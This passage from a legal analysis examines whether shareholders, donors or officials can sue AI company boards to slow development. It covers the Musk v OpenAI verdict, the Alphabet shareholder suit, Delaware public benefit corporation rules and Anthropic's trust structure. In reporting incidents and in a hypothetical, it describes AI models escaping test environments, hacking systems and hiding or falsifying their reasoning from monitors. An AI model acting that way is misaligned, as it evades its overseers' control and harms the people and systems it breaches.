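These cases should have less trouble with standing, because a state attorney general doesn't have to show lost money as a campaign group does in California. The remedies are harder to justify. Evidence that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm supports an order about teenagers and chatbots, but it has little to do with whether OpenAI should let AI systems improve themselves. A requirement that AI be "aligned with human values" is also about as vague as the orders Trower refused to make against Shell. Florida's request for outside oversight is more practical, because a judge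 could check whether an independent body had approved a model without deciding whether the model was safe.

### A lawsuit against slowing down together

AI companies can also be sued for slowing development. In September 2026 an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

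American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Anyone suing AI companies for agreeing to slow down for safety would probably cite that case.

The antitrust threat is much smaller for a company that slows down on its own, since it has not agreed anything with a rival. But such a company is also the most likely to lose customers while its rivals carry on, so its directors have a commercial reason to refuse to slow down. A court order that bound all the leading developers should avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a judge instead of making a deal. That is one practical advantage of the California suit over a claim against a single board.

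### Musk v OpenAI: a mission claim that came too late

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million before he left its board in 2018, according to Daily Journal. He sued in federal court in California in August 2024. He argued that OpenAI had taken charitable donations to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had then turned it into a business that made them rich.

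The two main claims that reached trial in 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives money or property for a charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping gains one is not entitled to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust by investing in the company.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the figure at up to $180 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

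On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. Daily Journal reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the dates were in dispute.

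The jury's verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed too. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). She had said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Even a successful appeal on the time limit would probably only give Musk another chance to argue about OpenAI's mission.

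The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or on how far a safety mission binds a board. It also did not decide whether OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy was right that Musk had given his money without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public (2026)). If that is right, a donor who shares a charity's goals but writes no conditions into the gift has little to enforce in court, though a public official may still be able to act.

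Musk's case concerned who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, so even a win would not have answered the question about speed. OpenAI could have given its foundation $150 billion and kept training models just as quickly.

The time limit is a particular problem for mission claims because an organisation usually drifts from its purpose gradually. A donor may have little proof of a breach at the first sign of change, and by the time there is enough proof, the time limit may have been running for years. A claim about a single new decision, such as releasing a model against the safety team's advice, would be less vulnerable to this defence because the claimant could date the breach.

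### Alphabet and Apple: suing directors over training data

The shareholder suits at Alphabet and Apple bear more directly on directors' duties. Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed a derivative claim in a federal court in California on 11 November 2026, the day before the four groups sued. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) reports that he named 13 directors and officers, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

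Rosen alleges that they adopted an unlawful business strategy. He says Google trained its language and image models on several pirated datasets and took music and lyrics from YouTube. He also says it extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the speakers' written consent, which would break an Illinois biometric privacy law. He calls the strategy a bad-faith one of asking for forgiveness instead of approval.

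Most of the red flags cited in the complaint against Alphabet's board are other lawsuits. Copyright holders had been suing Google over AI training since July 2023, an earlier biometric case had cost it $100 million, and Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes the complaint's description of the result as a "tidal wave of litigation".

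Rosen wants a declaration that the defendants breached their duties, compensation for Alphabet, and better oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric law. He also alleges that the directors broke federal rules against misleading shareholders when asking for their votes.

In August 2026, a shareholder filed a similar derivative suit against Apple's directors and executives. The shareholder alleges that they knowingly used copyrighted works to develop Apple's AI services, even though they knew copyright holders might sue (Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

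Both shareholders allege that directors let the company break the law, which is easier to pursue under Delaware case law than a claim that they misjudged a risk. Directors have wide discretion over risk but none to break the law for profit. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law should govern its directors' duties even though the case is in California. Apple is incorporated in California, where judges often look to Delaware decisions for guidance.

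The easier route is still hard, because a lawsuit is only an accusation and many copyright cases against AI developers depend on whether training counts as fair use. Directors who relied on lawyers' advice that it does may have been wrong without being disloyal, like TransUnion's directors, who believed their company was obeying a regulator's order. Rosen's emphasis on pirated datasets helps him, because using stolen copies is harder to defend than training on works the company bought. He will still need to show that the board knew about the pirated datasets. Alphabet's directors had not responded in the case by 13 November, and neither suit appears to have produced a ruling.

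By Rosen's figures, Page and Brin together hold more than half of Alphabet's voting power, so other shareholders cannot vote the board out. This weakens one of the usual reasons for courts to defer to the board.

A complete victory for Rosen would make Google more careful about its data. It might have to buy licences or retrain some models, which could cause delays, but it could then build systems as powerful as it liked. The losses he cites are settlements and legal bills, and a board can avoid them without asking whether its technology is becoming too dangerous.

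### No claim yet that a board went too fast

As of early December 2026, no shareholder, donor or public official appears to have asked a court to rule that an AI company's directors breached their duties by developing AI too quickly. The alleged hacks give such a claimant a more concrete basis for a claim than ClientEarth had, because they are specific failures inside particular companies. But a shareholder would also have to show how the hacks harmed the company, and that the board knew of the danger and ignored it in bad faith.

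Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The four groups have since tried to do so without using company law.

Investors can also sue when a company is slower than they expected. Bot Mutiny reports that an Alphabet shareholder has brought a proposed class action alleging that the company misled investors about when it would launch its AI model Gemini 3.5 Pro. The suit is over the allegedly misleading statements rather than the delay itself, so a board that wants to slow down can avoid this kind of claim by being honest about its timetable.

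## Who could sue an AI company's board, and for breach of which duty

Who can sue, and for breach of which duty, depends on the company's legal form. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, are *public benefit corporations*, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. Harm to outsiders is at least relevant to the directors' duties at Anthropic, so a complaint about it has more basis there than at Alphabet, where it would fail, although other rules still make it hard to win.

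### Ordinary corporations

Someone suing Alphabet's board to make the company slow down has to argue, as ClientEarth did about Shell, that the danger will hurt the company itself. This is hardest to show when the harm can't be traced to one developer. In the most extreme scenarios, no one would survive to bring or face a lawsuit.

A cautious board has less freedom than usual when someone wants to buy the company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate, because he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

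Bringing a suit is comparatively easy. According to Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for a derivative claim against an ordinary corporation's directors, so one share can be enough if the claimant owned it at the time of the alleged wrong.

### The duty to balance

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such corporations, including Anthropic, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

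A shareholder of a public benefit corporation can complain that the board neglected the public without showing that the neglect will also hurt the company. James McRitchie could not do that at Meta. But the rest of section 365 makes the board's duty much weaker than it seems.

Directors owe no duty to the public under these provisions. The board must weigh the interests of people who fear that an Anthropic model will endanger them, but only shareholders can sue the board for weighing those interests badly.

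The section also protects directors by treating them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the English test that ClientEarth failed to meet against Shell. The section doesn't fix how much weight each interest should get, so a board that read its safety evaluations, discussed them and carried on would probably be protected.

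Directors do not automatically lose that protection by owning stock, because stock ownership by itself creates a conflict of interest only if it would do so at an ordinary corporation. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the initial offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. Two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and a judge would not treat them as conflicted about slowing down merely because they own the stock.

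Finally, failing to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore protect directors from paying damages for that failure, which also makes it harder for a shareholder to show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

A shareholder has a better chance if the board never did any balancing, because a decision made without considering the public was hardly an informed one. Section 366 helps a little by requiring the company to give shareholders, at least every two years, a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts about how well it has done. A statement that omitted a danger the board knew about would be useful evidence for the shareholder, though a thorough one would help the directors,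 as Shell's climate strategy helped Shell's directors.

### Two per cent or two million dollars

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

OpenAI was unlisted and worth $500 billion in October 2025, so the 2% threshold came to $10 billion of shares. It does not appear to have listed since, and a higher valuation would raise that amount. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the foundation about 26%. Employees and other investors could combine their shares to reach 2%, but most of those who could meet the threshold stand to make money from OpenAI's growth.

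Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), so shareholders can now bring a balancing claim with a $2 million stake, or 24,097 shares at the offering price. The 2% stake required before listing would be worth $30 billion at the company value given in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Going public therefore cut the minimum stake needed to bring the claim by a factor of about 15,000.

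A pension fund, a rich individual or a group of employees could meet that requirement, but a campaign group that buys a token stake could not. ClientEarth, for example, owned 27 shares in Shell. The same number of Anthropic shares would have cost $2,241 at the offering price.

The limit once applied only to derivative suits, as Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. It now also covers "any other type of action", so a shareholder cannot avoid it by suing personally. As worded, though, it covers only claims to enforce the balancing duty. Public benefit corporations remain subject to the rest of Delaware corporate law, including the duty of oversight. A shareholder with a single share could therefore still accuse Anthropic's board of ignoring red flags, but the claim would have to be about harm to Anthropic.

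Judges have had few chances to interpret these rules. The publicly traded public benefit corporations named by ABC News include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. All three are much smaller than Anthropic, and none is in a business that might have to stop for the public's sake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

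### The OpenAI Foundation and its purpose

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The foundation has no shareholders who could complain that its caution cost them dividends. But its stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and if OpenAI slows down and loses value, the foundation will have less to spend on charitable work. Its directors could honestly disagree about whether speed or caution serves the mission better. A judge would probably give them wide discretion, as Green gave the trustees in *Butler-Sloss*.

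Enforcement is difficult because OpenAI is meant to benefit everyone. If everyone could sue, the foundation would face claims from people who wanted opposite things. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's has authority because the foundation is incorporated there, and California's because the foundation operates and holds charitable assets there.

Under a California statute, a charity's directors and officers can also sue over misuse of its assets. So can people with a contractual or property interest in those assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue. Donors who attached no conditions to their gifts usually cannot. Musk's case against OpenAI left open whether he could sue as a donor, because he had sued too late.

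A dissenting director would be a well-informed claimant but might soon be voted off the board. In *Turner v Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that directors who sue and then lose their seats can continue the case. A director of the OpenAI Foundation may not be able to rely on that ruling, because the foundation is a Delaware corporation. In 2008 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on its behalf, reasoning that shareholders could sue instead. A charity has no shareholders, which is a good argument for letting its directors sue, but a director would have to win that argument before the court considered the merits.

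### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to oppose its 2025 restructuring, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main commitments were that:

- only the foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can also remove them;
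- on safety and security issues, those directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests;
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's;
- the attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

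OpenAI's commitment about safety decisions goes well beyond section 365, under which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can weigh profits against a danger to the public. OpenAI's directors have to leave profits out of those decisions. But if they sincerely believe that slowing down would let a less careful rival take the lead, they can still argue that carrying on serves the mission and humanity's interest.

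The committee has the power to halt a release but no duty to do so, so it does nothing wrong merely by not using that power. An attorney general would have to show that the failure to use it betrayed the charity's purpose. Halting a release also does not necessarily stop development, because a company can keep training a model and using it internally.

The attorneys general could probably enforce the commitments in court, though no judge appears to have ruled on them. Bonta's case looks slightly stronger because OpenAI signed an agreement with his office. Jennings could use her general powers over charities and point out that she withheld her objection because of OpenAI's promises. A judge could easily check who sits on which board. Proving that directors considered profits in a safety decision would be harder and would depend on minutes and emails.

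Members of the public cannot enforce OpenAI's commitments or make an attorney general do so. A shareholder might be able to rely on them if OpenAI Group's charter contains the same rules, because directors must obey the charter. Otherwise, enforcement depends on two elected attorneys general, who have many other cases and whose states benefit from having large companies. One of them, Rob Bonta of California, announced that OpenAI had agreed to stay in the state.

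### The two shares that control Anthropic

Control of Anthropic depends on two special shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

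The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote. Anthropic says in its filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Trower told ClientEarth that shareholders who disliked Shell's strategy could vote at a general meeting. Anthropic's Class A holders could not change the company's strategy that way, at least while the founders agree among themselves. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

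Four trustees were in office in late October, with one seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, according to Anthropic, so they have less reason than most people around the company to want it to grow. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

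Anthropic's trustees cannot order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and replace the directors they elected if those directors refuse to act. The board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

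### Who can compel the trustees?

The beneficiaries of an ordinary private trust can take its trustees to court. Anthropic's trust is a *purpose trust*, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people, so someone else has to enforce it.

Anthropic's outside lawyers, who designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). According to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the Trust can be enforced by Anthropic itself or by any group of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The passage does not specify how much or how long.

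Neither Anthropic nor its large, long-standing stockholders are likely to help someone who thinks the trustees are too relaxed about danger. Anthropic acts through its board, and the trustees choose most of the board. The stockholders may care about safety, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. Outsiders are not on the list of those who can sue the trustees. Even a successful claim would probably only require the trustees to vote conscientiously, and they could then re-elect the same directors.

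People who find the trustees too cautious have had a more direct remedy than suing. Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Mowshowitz reads the 26 October filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust, which would leave it protected from outside investors but not from the people who build the models.

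### Drift and overreach

Lawyers disagree about how boards like these are likely to go wrong. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will slide towards maximising profit. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used takeovers to explain it. A bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by letting it pollute more can offer shareholders a higher price. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution accept the offer. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore have to let the company pollute more before a bidder does.

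The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, and Anthropic's founders have done that about as thoroughly as anyone could. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that a greater threat than shareholders comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology companies that supply an AI developer and also stand to share in its profits. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

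Anthropic's listing has made this worry more concrete. Alongside the public offering, it sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These investors cannot vote on most matters, but some supply the chips and computing power that Anthropic depends on, which gives them influence whatever kind of shares they hold.

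Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School fear the opposite problem, that directors who answer to nobody may overreach and harm both the investors and the mission (Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’*, 2026). They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and Fried and Reiter say the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights needed to keep the sales going, so the board did not achieve its aim either.

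They interpreted the Altman affair the same way, because it endangered the investors' money and several prominent safety researchers later left OpenAI. Writing before the listing, they thought Anthropic's investors were better protected because a supermajority could remove the trustees, but they also thought this "kill switch" might make the trustees less effective on safety.

Fried and Reiter are right that a board can damage its own cause by acting clumsily. But their examples also support the fear that a company will drift from its mission, because the boards defending the mission lost both times. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within a week. On this evidence, directors who try to restrain a leading AI company are more likely to be overpowered than to overstep unchecked. These are only two cases, though, and neither board was acting on a clear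 and public finding that a product was dangerous, which would have been harder for employees and investors to oppose.

Courts are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because section 365 protects a board whichever side it favors. An Anthropic investor would have to show that the board's decision was uninformed, conflicted or one that nobody of sound judgment would approve, whether the complaint was that the directors had sacrificed too much profit or that they had taken too much risk with humanity's future.

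## Testing a claim that an AI company's board must slow development

Nobody has yet brought a case claiming that an AI company's board must slow development, so a forecast has to start from an invented one. The company, Larch AI, is hypothetical, and so are its model and shareholders.

Larch is a Delaware public benefit corporation with shares on Nasdaq. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI safely for humanity's long-term benefit, and excuses its directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under its published safety policy, before Larch releases a model, an outside laboratory will try 1,000 times to make it break out of a sealed test environment. Larch will not release a model that breaks out more than once. Larch is about to release a model far more capable than its last one and to start training the next. A pension fund with $5 million of Larch shares asks the Delaware Court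 of Chancery to stop both.

The fund could put its case in three ways:

- The *strategy claim* says that the directors must adopt a safer strategy.
- The *oversight claim* says that the board had no working system for safety reports, or ignored the red flags it received.
- The *release-test claim* says that Larch must not release the model until it passes the test in Larch's own policy.

### Standing

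The fund can start a suit more easily than ClientEarth or the USS members could. Its stake exceeds the $2 million that section 367 requires for a claim to enforce the duty to balance, and an oversight claim has no minimum stake.

The harder requirement is to show that asking Larch's board to sue would be futile. *Marchand* helps the fund most here because the court treated ties of friendship and gratitude as evidence that a director was not impartial, but the fund would have to find similar ties on Larch's board.

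This step could end the strategy claim, because Larch's charter leaves the directors with little risk of personal liability for it. The fund has a better chance with the oversight claim, which alleges bad faith.

### The strategy claim and the Shell precedent

Larch's legal form gives the fund one advantage over ClientEarth. Under section 365, the fund does not have to show that harm to outsiders will also reduce Larch's profits.

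But in *Butler-Sloss*, Green treated the charities' purpose as permitting restraint, not requiring it, which shows that a stated purpose may compel little. An English charity ruling does not bind a Delaware judge, but the reasoning fits Larch well because its charter commits it to *developing* AI as well as to safety. A board that stopped developing AI would also have to explain how it was serving the mission.

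*Citigroup* is the most damaging precedent for the fund's argument that the directors breached their duty. Larch's directors knew the danger, discussed it and carried on, and Delaware judges treat that as a business decision even if it ends in disaster. In the Shell case, Trower quoted an older ruling that judges will not act as "a kind of supervisory board" over managers' honest decisions, and a Delaware judge would reach the same result by different wording.

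The fund would also struggle to say what it wants the court to order. An order to "adopt a safer strategy" would be as vague as the injunction ClientEarth wanted. The fund could instead ask for a limit on the computing power Larch may use to train a model, but then it would have to justify the number. The appeal court in The Hague refused to set a percentage for Shell even though it accepted a global figure for cutting emissions, and there is no accepted figure for AI.

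### How the evidence on AI compares with the evidence on climate

The fund should have no trouble showing that AI is dangerous, because people who run AI companies have repeatedly said so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. A similar statement by Larch's chief executive would, like the risk warnings in Shell's annual reports, shift the dispute from whether the risk exists to whether the board's response was good enough.

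The climate claimants had better science than people suing an AI company would have. Researchers agree on what causes global warming and can estimate how much warming will follow from a given quantity of emissions. Nobody can estimate the probability of disaster from a given amount of computing power. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about what will probably happen if AI systems start designing better AI systems.

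Surveys of experts are a poor substitute. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, it asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

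Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions about extinction. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about similar outcomes in four ways. The median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others, so the choice among those wordings made little difference.

Who answers seems to matter more. When the audience at a public Harvard event answered a question adapted from the same survey, the median response was between 40% and 60%. The gap is not surprising, since the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years after the survey. But Larch's lawyers would use it to argue that such estimates depend more on who is asked than on how great the danger is.

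A newer survey is more relevant to the fund's case. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This would help show that the fund's position is respectable, but not that Larch's is indefensible, partly because a researcher can want the whole industry to slow down and still think it pointless for one company to do so alone.

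The fund can reasonably reply that a 5% risk is too high when the stakes are this large. No sensible engineer would open a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing, and here all of humanity is on the bridge. That argument seems right ethically, but it is weaker as evidence against Larch's directors. The 5% is an informed guess about everything that all AI developers might ever do, so a judge can't use it to determine how much danger Larch's next model would add.

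Evidence about the model itself, such as test results, records of escapes and memos from safety staff, would be much more useful. The fund also needs these documents for the oversight claim.

### The oversight claim and the Boeing precedent

The fund does not need to rely on Larch's mission for this version of the claim. A judge should readily accept that model safety is as central to Larch as food safety was to Blue Bell.

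*Boeing* is the fund's best precedent. If an earlier Larch model had broken out of its test environment and hacked a hospital, and the directors had treated the incident as a publicity problem and never discussed delaying the next release, their conduct would closely resemble that of Boeing's board after the first crash. But one serious meeting about whether to delay, properly recorded in the minutes, would defeat most of the claim.

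The claim depends on the kind of danger the board overlooked, as well as on the board's inattention. In *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds*, the directors won partly because the warnings did not show that the company was breaking the law. A report that Larch's models get into other people's computers would therefore help the fund more than a report that AI might end civilisation, because the hacking has already happened and could expose Larch to lawsuits and investigations.

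Even a win might not slow Larch down. If the board has no reporting system, the natural remedy is to require one. A judge could hardly block the release because the board failed to read its safety reports, except perhaps until the directors had read them. Most such cases that get past dismissal settle, and Boeing's settlement set no limit on production.

### What would count as board knowledge?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also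 told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

If Mills had written the article about Larch, it would show what some employees believed, but it would not by itself prove that Larch's directors knew anything. Delaware judges look at what reached the board, and in *Marchand* they did not treat the managers' knowledge of the listeria tests as the directors' knowledge.

Other statements suggest that senior people share the worry. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September to warn the public, wrote that executives who choose their words carefully in the press express fear in private. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns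 of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People in such jobs are likely to brief directors, but their signatures do not show what they told the directors.

How useful a warning is to the fund depends on how specific it is and who received it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an alarming opinion, but the opinion is about AI in general, and a director could hear it and reasonably disagree. Mills also quotes a September post by Anthropic's alignment lead that development is quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". That warning is more useful because it comes from someone whose job is safety and concerns the company's own ability to cope. The best evidence would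 be a signed memo to the directors saying that a named model had escaped during testing and that the safety team advised against releasing it.

An article like Mills's could still help the fund find such a memo, because detailed press reports can help a shareholder show enough grounds for suspicion to inspect board papers. The fund could then ask what the directors did about the safety team's doubts or, if the doubts had stopped at the chief executive's office, why the board had no way of hearing them.

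The companies have answers to both questions. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer. Directors who can point to steps like these look more like TransUnion's board, which tried to fix a problem, than like Boeing's.

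Coxon would be an awkward witness for the fund. Despite resigning in protest, he does not think Anthropic is currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears that competition will eventually push even careful companies into taking greater risks. That is a good argument for regulation, but not an accusation that any director acted in bad faith.

Low safety grades from outside groups would add little to such a claim. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety in its summer 2026 index, even though Anthropic had the best overall grade of any company assessed. These grades suggest that the whole industry is badly prepared, not that a particular board ignored its own warnings.

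A company that dismantles its safeguards is more exposed to such a claim. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* repeated a report that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. If Larch had closed the team that sent safety reports to its board without replacing it, the fund could argue that the directors had knowingly stopped monitoring safety. Moving the same work to another department would not support that argument, because directors have wide freedom to decide how they receive information.

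### The release-test claim

The third version avoids the problem that defeated both ClientEarth and Milieudefensie, because Larch chose the limit itself. The fund can ask the court to bar Larch from releasing this model until the outside laboratory reports no more than one escape in 1,000 attempts. The order forbids a single act and ends once the model passes, so nobody has to supervise the business and the judge needs to read only one laboratory report.

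The 2021 Dutch order against Shell is a helpful model because it also set a number and left the company to decide how to meet it. Trower, however, relied on a 1990s case in which the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to keep a store open, even though its lease required it to. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that a promise can be definite enough to support a claim for damages but too imprecise for a judge to enforce with an order. Larch's test is probably precise enough, but the tests that real companies apply leave more room for judgment.

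In August, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. By early September it had decided that Astra did reach a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, but it still planned a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

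Anthropic reasoned similarly in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's view that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both responses may be sensible. But if a policy says "release only with adequate safeguards", a judge will leave it to the board to decide what is adequate. The strength of the release-test claim therefore depends on how the test is worded.

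A ban on release could also leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic uses an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" inside the company and has no current plans to release it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts other developers' models. An order against release would not have prevented that hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The fund could ask for an order that covers internal use, but only if Larch's policy also covers it.

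### Can the board simply change its policy?

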